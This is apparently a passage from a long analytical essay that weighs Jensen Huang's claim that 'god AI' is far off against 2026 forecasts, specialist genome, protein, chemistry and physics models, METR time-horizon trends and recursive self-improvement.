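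Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect this. In his introduction, Patel gives Erdil's probability as around 20% before 2029. Erdil himself was slightly more cautious, saying "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years, a period that ends in late 2029. Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%. He expects AI companies to fully automate their research soon, and considers it slightly more likely than not that this will happen in 2027. He thinks weaknesses such as needing too much data would then "melt away relatively quickly".

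The other outcome is full automation, meaning that AI can do all the work that people do. Erdil's median for it is 2040, so he gives it a 50% chance of happening by then. If an intelligence explosion would soon lead to full automation, it accounts for 10 to 20 of those 50 percentage points, and more ordinary progress accounts for the other 30 to 40. He therefore expects AI to reach full automation even without an intelligence explosion.

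His forecast used to be much longer. In 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching a company to automate all work, Patel interviewed them both, and the opening topic was why AGI would take another three decades. He now expects full automation, which is if anything harder than AGI, in about 13 years.

Erdil's estimate of a one in ten or one in five chance that AI will overtake every human expert within three years is very high for something with such large consequences, so he should not be counted as a sceptic. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan either way. He also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the robots arrive by then, the gap LeCun sees between AI's abilities in language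 and in the physical world will look much smaller.

### When AI exists and when it changes anything

All of these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus more on how soon it will affect society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend on people and organisations, which change slowly.

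Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Many people who expect superintelligence predict that it will cure nearly all diseases within a few years. Others usually reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI designs the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree but object to stopping there, and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argued against treating AI as something like a separate species. They still make the comparison, but in November they stressed that they take recursive self-improvement seriously and are starting a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards it.

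Their main argument does not directly address when god AI will exist, because Huang defined it by what it understands. An AI could understand the cell perfectly while hospitals worked as before. Slow institutions would delay god AI only where they also delay the experiments it has to learn from.

Another part of their work does bear on the date. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. This fits what Hassabis said at Davos about hypotheses, and it weakens the argument that AI will soon automate its own development. But one round of tests cannot show how long the weakness will last, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They give no date for AGI or anything beyond it.

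### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each person's most recent dated forecast, with earlier ones where they help. The last column compares each target with Huang's definition of god AI.

| Who | Target | Date or probability | When they said it | Would it be god AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | God AI | "Someday", on a "biblical" or "galactic" scale | January 2026 | Yes, by definition |
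| Amodei | Powerful AI, smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | Likely if trends continue for another year or two | June 2026 | Not necessarily |
| Altman | Early superintelligence | Perhaps a couple of years | February 2026 | Not necessarily |
| Altman | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | October 2025 | No |
| Pachocki | An "avalanche" of advances in pretraining | Conceivable as soon as 2027 | November 2026 | No |
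| Musk | AI smarter than any human | 2026, or 2027 at the latest | January 2026 | Not necessarily |
| Musk | AI smarter than all humans together | 2030 or 2031 | January 2026 | Very probably |
| Hinton | AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 | 2023; in November 2026 he said it was closer than expected | Not necessarily |
| Hassabis | AGI, with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 50% within the decade; later, two to three years | January 2026; October 2026 | No |
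| Sutskever | AI that learns like a person and becomes superhuman | Five to 20 years | November 2025 | Not at first |
| Karpathy | An agent that works like an employee | About a decade | October 2025 | No |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence | No date; never from text alone | July to November 2026 | No |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years | November 2026 | Not necessarily |
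| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 | November 2026 | Not necessarily |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 | November 2026 | Not necessarily |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Society transformed by AI | No date; institutions set the pace | November 2026 | No |

Most of these people forecast something less than god AI. They measure AI against human beings, either ordinary people or the very best, and even the best fall well short of "supremely well". Huang's statement about god AI could still be true if Hassabis's AGI arrived in 2029 and Erdil's full automation in 2040. The entries marked "not necessarily" have a target that is high enough to include god AI but does not require it.

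A forecast directly contradicts Huang only if it claims that AI will exceed all humans in every field. Musk's forecast for 2030 or 2031 is the only dated one that clearly does so. Amodei's remark in January about "essentially everything" came close. Altman's position is harder to classify. Fortune described the superintelligence he talks about as AI smarter than all humans combined, which would meet the same standard as Musk's forecast, but Altman himself described a lower standard in February.

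## How close current models come to Huang's definition

Most of the forecasts compare AI with people in general, whereas Huang's definition lists six "languages". Laboratories publish test results for most of these, so it is possible to check how much of god AI already exists in separate models. By late 2026 specialist models were well ahead of unaided human experts at many tasks involving genomes, proteins and molecules. Two models had learned both English and proteins and beat protein specialists on some tests, but no model came close to covering all six languages.

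### How DNA, molecules and fluids become "languages"

Huang has long used this comparison. Kelleher's *NVIDIA CEO* quotes him telling a healthcare conference that AI can learn "the language of almost anything with structure" and translate between such languages, for instance from text to protein. In a conversation transcribed by the Milken Institute (2025), he said tokens are basically numbers that a computer can turn into words, images, chemicals or proteins.

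A programmer first encodes the data as a sequence of tokens, then trains a model to predict the missing or next ones. DNA is the easiest case because it already has an alphabet of four letters. Here is a very short made-up gene:

ATG GCC TGG AAA TAA

A cell translates a gene three letters at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, specifies either an amino acid or the end of the protein. In the sequence ATG GCC TGG AAA TAA, the first four codons specify methionine, alanine, tryptophan and lysine, and the last means "stop". Biologists abbreviate the resulting protein as MAWK, with one letter for each amino acid.

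Suppose a model has the first eight letters, ATGGCCTG, and must predict the ninth. G would give the amino acid tryptophan, and C or T would give cysteine. A would make TGA, another stop codon, which would end the protein after two amino acids. A protein that short is useless, so evolution rarely leaves an A there, and a model trained on enough genes will give A a low probability. The model doesn't need to be taught about codons, because training adjusts it to reduce the average of −log *p*, the measure Pachocki used for text, and learning the pattern of codons improves its predictions.

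The same probabilities can help identify harmful mutations. A researcher calculates log *p*(mutated sequence) − log *p*(original sequence), and a large drop suggests that natural selection tends to remove the change. In the example, changing the sixth letter from C to T should lower the log probability only slightly, because GCT also codes for alanine, while changing the ninth from G to A should lower it a lot.

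"Protein language" and "amino acid language" are both the string MAWK in this example, so the two count as one item here.

Other data need more work. Latent Space's *ESM* explains that the ESM family of protein models learned by predicting amino acids that developers had hidden at random, using the sequence on both sides. Chemists can write a small molecule as text, so ethanol becomes CCO, two carbon atoms and an oxygen with the hydrogens left out. For a physical field, such as the speed of a fluid at every point in a pipe, a programmer records values on a grid, cuts the grid into patches and trains a model to predict the patches a moment later. A field has no alphabet, and training usually reduces the numerical error instead of −log *p*. "Language" is a loose metaphor here, but the model still predicts the missing part from the rest.

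### A test for "supremely well"

Huang did not say what counts as "supremely well", so any test requires choosing a standard. A reasonable one is that an AI must do at least as well as the best specialist model and the best human experts on every item. This is demanding because an AI fails if it falls short on a single item, and because the standard rises whenever a specialist improves.

A fair comparison between a model and a person would use an expert with the usual software and a laboratory, because beating an unaided biologist at predicting a protein's shape means very little.

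Of the items in Huang's definition, AI has come furthest on human language. No specialist model is clearly better at it than the leading general models, which write fluently about almost any subject. Benchmarks won't settle whether they write as well as the best novelists, because that is partly a matter of taste.

### Genomes

Evo 2 is the broadest genome model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, developed it with Nvidia and several universities, and trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes. It predicted the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy in early tests, according to *Evo 2 Trained on 128,000 Genomes Can Now Design Bacterial-Scale DNA* (2026). But its developers begin their Nature paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), by observing that biologists still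 cannot predict the effects of many kinds of genomic change.

Evo 2 doesn't lead on every task, even though its largest version has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) describes another model, Gengram-10B, that beat Evo 2 at classifying DNA from primates and other mammals. Gengram-10B uses fewer than three billion parameters at a time and was trained on less than a fortieth as much data.

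Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome works on a different problem, predicting what a stretch of DNA does inside a cell. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes how the model takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is. Nature Asia reported that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of genetic variants.

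*AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) announced AlphaGenome's successor on 11 November. A liver cell and a brain cell contain the same genome but use different parts of it, so AlphaGenome 2 also takes the type of cell as an input. The technical paper, *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues), describes adding data from 107 million single human cells. The researchers then tested whether the model could find the variants that change a gene's activity in particular types of cell. With the threshold set so that nine out of ten of its picks were correct, it found twice as many of these variants as earlier models.

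That is a big step, although the doubled figure may still be low. AlphaGenome 2 covers only humans and mice, and its million letters are a tiny part of the roughly three billion in a human genome. Evo 2 covers far more species but does not predict the same range of measurements, so even one item on Huang's list still needs more than one model.

Some scores for identifying harmful mutations look nearly perfect. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported that a classifier built on a genome model scored 0.997 on 839,000 known variants. This score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful variant above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

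A high score of this kind may depend heavily on where the variants are in the genome. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) found that differences between parts of the genome make the leading models look better than they are. For example, if 500 of 1,000 variants in protein-coding parts of the genome are harmful, but only ten of 1,000 elsewhere are, a rule that simply ranks every variant in the first group above every variant in the second scores about 0.82. Goodfire partly answers this objection by reporting that its classifier also beat its rivals within individual types of mutation, but a score of 0.997 does not mean that AI has learned almost everything about the genome.

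### Proteins

The evidence is more convincing for proteins, because researchers can make a designed protein and see whether it works. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a research organisation co-founded by Priscilla Chan, released ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which uses what ESMC has learned to predict proteins' three-dimensional structures. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that on FoldBench, a standard test of structure prediction, ESMFold2 predicted how an antibody attaches to its target acceptably well in 50% of cases, against 47% for AlphaFold 3. The lead is small, but ESMFold2 used only the protein itself, while AlphaFold 3 also used related sequences from other species.

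Biohub's researchers then used ESMFold2 to design proteins to bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36–88% of the small designs bound successfully, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the antibody-based designs. The successful designs had sequences with little in common with any in public databases, so the model wasn't just retrieving known proteins. The computer search took days, whereas developing a candidate of this kind typically takes three to four years.

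Huang has supported this field himself. In October the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, led by the Nobel laureate David Baker, released its first model developed jointly with Nvidia. *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that the release followed a grant of computing power from Huang's foundation, which Baker called "transformational". UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) says the model is open source and surpasses its predecessors on difficult design problems.

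DeepTech深科技's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026) took the breakup of Google DeepMind's original AlphaFold team on 29 July as a sign that protein AI had stagnated, which is hard to believe given the models released that autumn. Most of the team's members had already moved to other projects, including the company's general model, Gemini.

### Molecules

The best-known successor to AlphaFold 3 is IsoDDE, the drug-design system from Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach, 2026) reports that IsoDDE succeeds on 50% of the hardest pairs of proteins and small molecules, those least like anything in the training data, against 23% for AlphaFold 3. That is impressive, but IsoDDE still fails on half of these unfamiliar pairs, where drug designers most need help.

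IsoDDE also predicts how tightly a molecule will bind. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that it can beat the standard physics-based method without the laboratory-measured structure that method starts from. In another test, the company gave IsoDDE only the sequence of cereblon, a protein that drug designers had believed for 15 years to have one main site where a drug could attach. IsoDDE located that site and a hidden second one, which other researchers had recently found by experiment. A prediction made before the experiment would have been stronger evidence.

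Two startups, Geodesic Intelligence and SimpleX, claimed on 10 November to have overtaken IsoDDE. Geodesic was five months old and had 15 employees and a few hundred GPUs. 新智元's *10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (2026) reported that Geodesic's NovaAtom-Lite beat IsoDDE on FoldBench. SimpleX's model, Tetra-1, also works in ordinary language. The startups' results support Huang's claim that followers can stay close to a leader, at least in this field.

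Developers can fairly test such models only on structures that were not in their training data. The open-science project OpenBind helped in August by releasing 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, along with an open model (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

All of this covers only part of "molecular language". A chemist also has to know how to make a molecule, what it will react with and whether it is poisonous, and a prediction of how it fits into a protein doesn't provide that information.

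### Physics

Physics is the part of Huang's definition where current models are weakest. One example is Walrus, a general physics model that the research collaboration Polymathic AI released in late 2025. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 19 kinds of simulation, including plasmas, sound waves and flowing liquids. It beat earlier models of its type at predicting how such systems change over time.

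But the model learned from simulations, which were built on equations physicists already had. A model like this can be much faster than the original software, but it tends to copy that software's errors. It also deals mainly with things that flow, while a large part of physics concerns other subjects, such as particles, gravity, quantum mechanics and dark matter.

General models such as Claude and GPT approach physics through textbooks, equations and code. They can explain a theory and write a program to simulate it, but predicting raw measurements is a different skill. An AI that understood physics supremely well would need both skills, and presumably should also be able to find new laws, as in Hassabis's proposed test with the physics of 1905. No benchmark covers all of this, so nobody could show that an AI had met this standard.

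### What good scores miss

A model can predict something well without explaining it. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested language models on proteins of unknown function. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time, but its correct predictions don't show what the proteins do.

Biohub takes a more generous view of prediction. It argues that evolution keeps proteins that work, so a model that predicts well enough which proteins evolution keeps must have learned some of the physical rules behind them. The binders are good evidence for this, since they were new and worked. But the rules are hard to extract from the model's billions of parameters, and a biologist would normally expect someone who understood a protein to be able to explain it.

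The other problem is missing data, and Gayoso and colleagues give an example. Neighbouring genetic variants usually pass from parent to child together. If nearly everybody with variant A also has variant B, studying more people barely helps to show which variant affects a gene. Researchers can edit the variants one at a time to find out, but so far only at a limited number of places in the genome and in cells that are easy to work with. A larger model trained on the same observations may make a better guess, but researchers would still need an experiment to check it.

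Medicine has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because researchers can know that a molecule fits a protein without knowing whether blocking that protein will cure the patient. According to Dubach, drugs discovered with AI pass the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% of the time, compared with 40–65% historically. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeed whether or not they were discovered with AI. But trials take years, so these drugs come from older AI, and the figures are weak evidence about IsoDDE or ESMFold2.

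### Several languages in one model

Some developers have tried to train one model on several of these languages. Microsoft's NatureLM, from early 2025, was the broadest attempt. It had up to 46.7 billion parameters and treated text, small molecules, materials, proteins, DNA and RNA as sequences. Its developers reported that it matched or beat specialist models in several areas, but those models predate IsoDDE, ESMFold2 and AlphaGenome 2. NatureLM also did not learn to simulate physical fields.

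Tetra-1 covers only a few of the items on Huang's list, but in more depth. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026) explains that a general model normally has to send a protein problem to an outside tool such as AlphaFold, and that atomic detail is lost when the result comes back. Tetra-1 handles text and protein structure in the same model and alternates between them as it reasons. In tests on unfamiliar structures and on complexes of several molecules, it beat AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and Claude Opus 5.5. This matters for Huang's definition because it shows that a joint model can do at least as well as the specialists.

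The most surprising evidence comes from Claude, which Anthropic built as a general-purpose assistant, not a protein model. Tu gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 proteins from bacteria and similar microbes and had each model predict the next amino acid. The proteins came from families that almost nobody has written about, so a model could not have learned them from scientific papers. Tu then repeated the test with the same amino acids in a random order and subtracted that score, to remove what a model could get right just by knowing which amino acids are common.

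| Model | Type | Advantage over shuffled proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 points |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein specialist | 32.5 points |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein specialist | 27.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General | 1.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 points |

Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model that Tu ran. It did better on larger protein families, as one would expect if it had trained on the sequences themselves. The latest Claude models could also predict proteins that first became public after their training data ended.

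The test suits models that process a protein from left to right, while the ESM models normally use the sequence on both sides of a position. But when Tu let ESM-2, an older ESM model, use both sides, it scored 34.6 points, still well below Fable 5.2.

The table supports Huang's premise that proteins don't understand English, since GPT-6.2 Astra's excellent English was almost no help with these sequences. But the table undermines the conclusion he seems to draw from that premise, because the same model can learn both English and protein language if its developer trains it on both. Whether a general model learns protein language seems to depend more on its developer's choice of training data than on a scientific barrier.

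However, being able to predict the next amino acid does not show that Claude can predict a protein's structure as well as ESMFold2 or Tetra-1, and Tu's test did not involve genomes, chemistry or physics.

### General models with specialist tools

A general model can also use specialist software, as scientists do. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether coding agents could predict protein structures within a fixed time. According to the summary that accompanies the paper, the agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences and structures, but much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

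In another case, Claude was more successful than human protein engineers had been at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, wondered how Claude did this with the same tools as everybody else. Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer, explained that the main difference was that Claude ranked its designs with ESMFold2, which was new and not yet widely used. A person had put that choice into Claude's instructions. Claude also wasted a great deal of computing power.

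A general model combined with a protein model did better than the experts at a real laboratory task. Wilke reasonably gives most of the credit to the people who made ESMFold2, but Huang's definition concerns what an AI can do, regardless of who deserves the credit.

### One model or a system of models

How close current models come to god AI depends on whether god AI must be a single model, with one set of trained weights (also called parameters), or can be a system of models.

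| Item | One set of weights | A system of models |
|---|---|---|
| Human language | Close, though nobody can settle the comparison with the best writers | The same |
| Genome | No sign that a joint model matches AlphaGenome 2 and Evo 2 | Can match the specialists by using them, but still needs experiments |
| Proteins and amino acids | Passes some tests, but Claude Fable 5.2 and Tetra-1 are separate models | Close, and ahead of experts in at least one design task |
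| Molecules | Tetra-1 is strong on how molecules fit together, with the rest of chemistry unproven | Strong on binding, weaker on whether a drug will work |
| Physics | Far off | Good at simulation, unproven at finding new laws |

No single model meets Huang's whole definition, and the strongest results come from different models. A system that combines several models comes much closer but still doesn't meet it, mainly because of physics and the biology that nobody has measured.

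A system matches the best specialist model as soon as it can use that model, and when a better protein model comes out, an engineer can swap it in within days. To put the same skill into a single model, a developer has to collect the data, combine them with the other training data, train the model and check that it hasn't become worse at other things. The main obstacle to building the system may be commercial. Scientific American reported that Isomorphic Labs was keeping IsoDDE to itself, so nobody else can connect it to a general model without the company's permission.

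Besides matching the specialists, a system has to choose and combine tools at least as well as human experts do, because the experts can use the same tools. Claude met this standard when designing protein binders, with some help from the prompt, but the agents that could not pick out their own best structure did not.

Huang's remarks suggest, though not conclusively, that god AI would be a single model. Guo asked about a single "monolithic asset", and Huang had just told No Priors that AI *is* a system of models. If god AI could be a system of models too, it would only be a better version of what he was already describing, and a "galactic" timescale would be odd.

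The single-model reading therefore fits his forecast best, and on that reading he was right that god AI did not exist. But that reading also makes the definition less important in practice. A pharmaceutical company with a general model that used the best genome, protein and chemistry software would not care whether a single model did all the work, and neither would anyone worried about how such a system could be misused.

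## What the progress of 2026 says about the timescale

Huang claimed that god AI did not exist in January 2026, that no researcher then had a reasonable ability to create it, and that it was a "biblical" or "galactic" time away. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first could be true even if the third is false, and the progress of 2026 affects each differently.

Huang's first claim holds, since no single model had mastered all six of his languages by early December, let alone in January. His forecast that god AI would not appear "next year" also looks safe if he meant 2026.

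### "No reasonable ability"

The second claim is about what researchers could do in January, so later successes cannot directly refute it. A laboratory that solves a problem in November may have had no idea how to solve it in January. But the claim supports a long timescale only if research ability grows slowly, and in 2026 it grew very quickly, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

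The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, when ARC Prize launched it in March. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100%, the first perfect score, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Working out the rules of a strange system by trying things is a large part of science. But a game responds to each move immediately and for free, whereas experiments on cell cultures take time and money.

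In October AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that many conditions all hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Computer scientists had found better methods, but the time these took still grew exponentially. According to the hypothesis it always would, because no method could beat 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero.

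OpenAI's AI refuted this in work that the company released on 26 October, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

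The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

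In January 2026, one could fairly have said that no mathematician had any reasonable ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying for more than 160 years. Anyone who concluded from this that a proof was centuries away would have been wrong by the end of the year, and Huang reasons the same way about god AI.

The comparison is limited because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, a computer could check the result, and the proof required no new measurements. God AI has no agreed test, and nobody can work out by thought alone what an unmeasured protein does in a living cell. Still, the Riemann case shows that not knowing how to do something is little evidence of how long it will take.

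Mathematical talent is also different from the ability to build better AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to that ability with eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a person designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, which separates judgement from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, so it needed about 43% as much computation for the same progress. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

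The result matters because chips are a bottleneck in AI research. *Tastybench toward measuring research taste in LLM* describes "research taste" as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. By that reasoning, a laboratory that let Opus 5.5 choose its experiments might learn as much as it would with a much larger data centre. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and large projects may depend on different skills.

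Models did less well in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. Choosing which question to study may be harder for AI than choosing experiments once someone has set the question. But TASTE scores agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

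Huang's second claim was probably right when he made it. Nobody had published a credible plan for a single AI that would master every item on his list, and nobody has since. But he was describing the field in a single month, and its researchers, some of which are now AI systems, are improving fast.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of this improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the 50% time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, and a simple curve can describe the decline:

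log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is 50%.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. A model with a 27-hour horizon may need much less time than a person to finish a 27-hour task, and it may also fail quickly.

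The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Five days before Huang's interview came out, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

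Early in 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Then Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her first guess turned out to be very close, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Fast progress in 2026 therefore did not completely surprise people who followed the trend, which Huang could have consulted in January.

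### Extrapolating to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If the trend continues, the number of doublings between 27 hours and a year of work is:

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months each, 6.2 doublings take about 22 months. Counting from November 2026, that means that by autumn 2028 an AI would have a 50% chance of completing a software project that would take a skilled person a year.

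The date depends on the starting point and the pace, and researchers have questioned both. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the date by only about four months.

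A change in the growth rate would matter more. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024. It attributes the faster growth since then to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Laboratories at first used little of their computing power for this. To take an invented example, a laboratory that raised the share from 1% to 50% would get 50 times as much practice from the same chips, but it could do this only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total supply of computing power. The post predicted the resulting slowdown for 2026 or 2027, and METR's November figures show no sign of it yet.

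| Assumption | Doublings left | A 2,000-hour horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon and pace | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 7.4 | Early 2029 |
| Growth falls back to threefold a year | 6.2 | Autumn 2030 |

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned the usual curve's assumption that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian found that difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so part of the early growth required relatively little improvement in ability. The usual assumption held up fairly well outside that range, but the data provide little evidence about tasks that take weeks or months.

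METR will also struggle to check the extrapolation along the way. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. With year-long tasks, this would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person, and cost more than $60 million at the same hourly rate.

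### Why this is not a forecast of god AI

An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon in software could be useless at reading a genome. The tasks used to measure that horizon barely cover most of Huang's list. The models of biology and physics that do cover it are improving at their own rates, which nobody has combined into a single trend. A task can also be long without requiring any new ideas. Moving a large program from one programming language to another, for example, may take a person a year.

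Success half the time is also a low standard. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrected mistakes, an AI with a 50% chance of success at each would finish about one project in a thousand.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines this gap between benchmarks and useful work by comparing horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures on what their models do for their own staff. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's models reliably handled only about 12 minutes of real work.

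That estimate seems too high, because METR measured only 27 hours in November at the easier standard of 50% success. Some tasks that employees give AI may also be impossible, which would lower any 80% horizon. But Naam's main point fits OpenAI's success rate of 46% on research tasks lasting two to four hours. That rate puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at a few hours, compared with METR's 27.

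If the horizon starts at 12 minutes at 80% success, it must double 13.3 times to reach a year of work. That would take until autumn 2030 at METR's pace, or until early 2035 at the slower pace of tripling every year. Naam thinks the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark one, so even these dates could be too early.

AI has improved least at open-ended work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on a fourth measure had not sped up, although there was too little older data to be sure. Kapoor and colleagues had described the same gap between checkable and open-ended tasks.

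METR included some judgement tasks in its November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not last, but a researcher trying to build god AI would have to be able to design good tests.

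Slow physical experiments remain the hardest obstacle to overcome, and Amodei also acknowledged them as a limit. The mathematical progress of 2026 gives no information about this obstacle because none of it required a laboratory.

### Huang on recursive self-improvement

The most important argument that god AI will arrive soon is that AI could take over improving AI. Huang addressed this at the All-In Summit on 14 September. In the Chinese transcript that 龙玥 published, he explained how the familiar methods behind recursive self-improvement fit together. A model learns from examples it is given, accumulates skills and reflects on its mistakes. Developers can then improve it with little computation through low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. Later they retrain the original model on everything it has learned.

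Huang complained that some people had weaponized the term to suggest a technology spiralling out of control. He said a company could use these methods internally, but before releasing a product it has to evaluate it, test it and make sure the new version has not become worse at something the old one could do. On the same stage, he called the choice between rapid innovation and safety false, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

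This is a reasonable and plain description of the methods, but ordinary engineering can be extremely fast. Huang himself expected it to make AI hardware 100,000 to a million times better in ten years. A laboratory can also use an unreleased model to build the next one before finishing the tests that Huang wanted. His answer is somewhat persuasive as a response to the fear that companies will lose control, but he did not explain why god AI would still be thousands of years away if AI improves AI.

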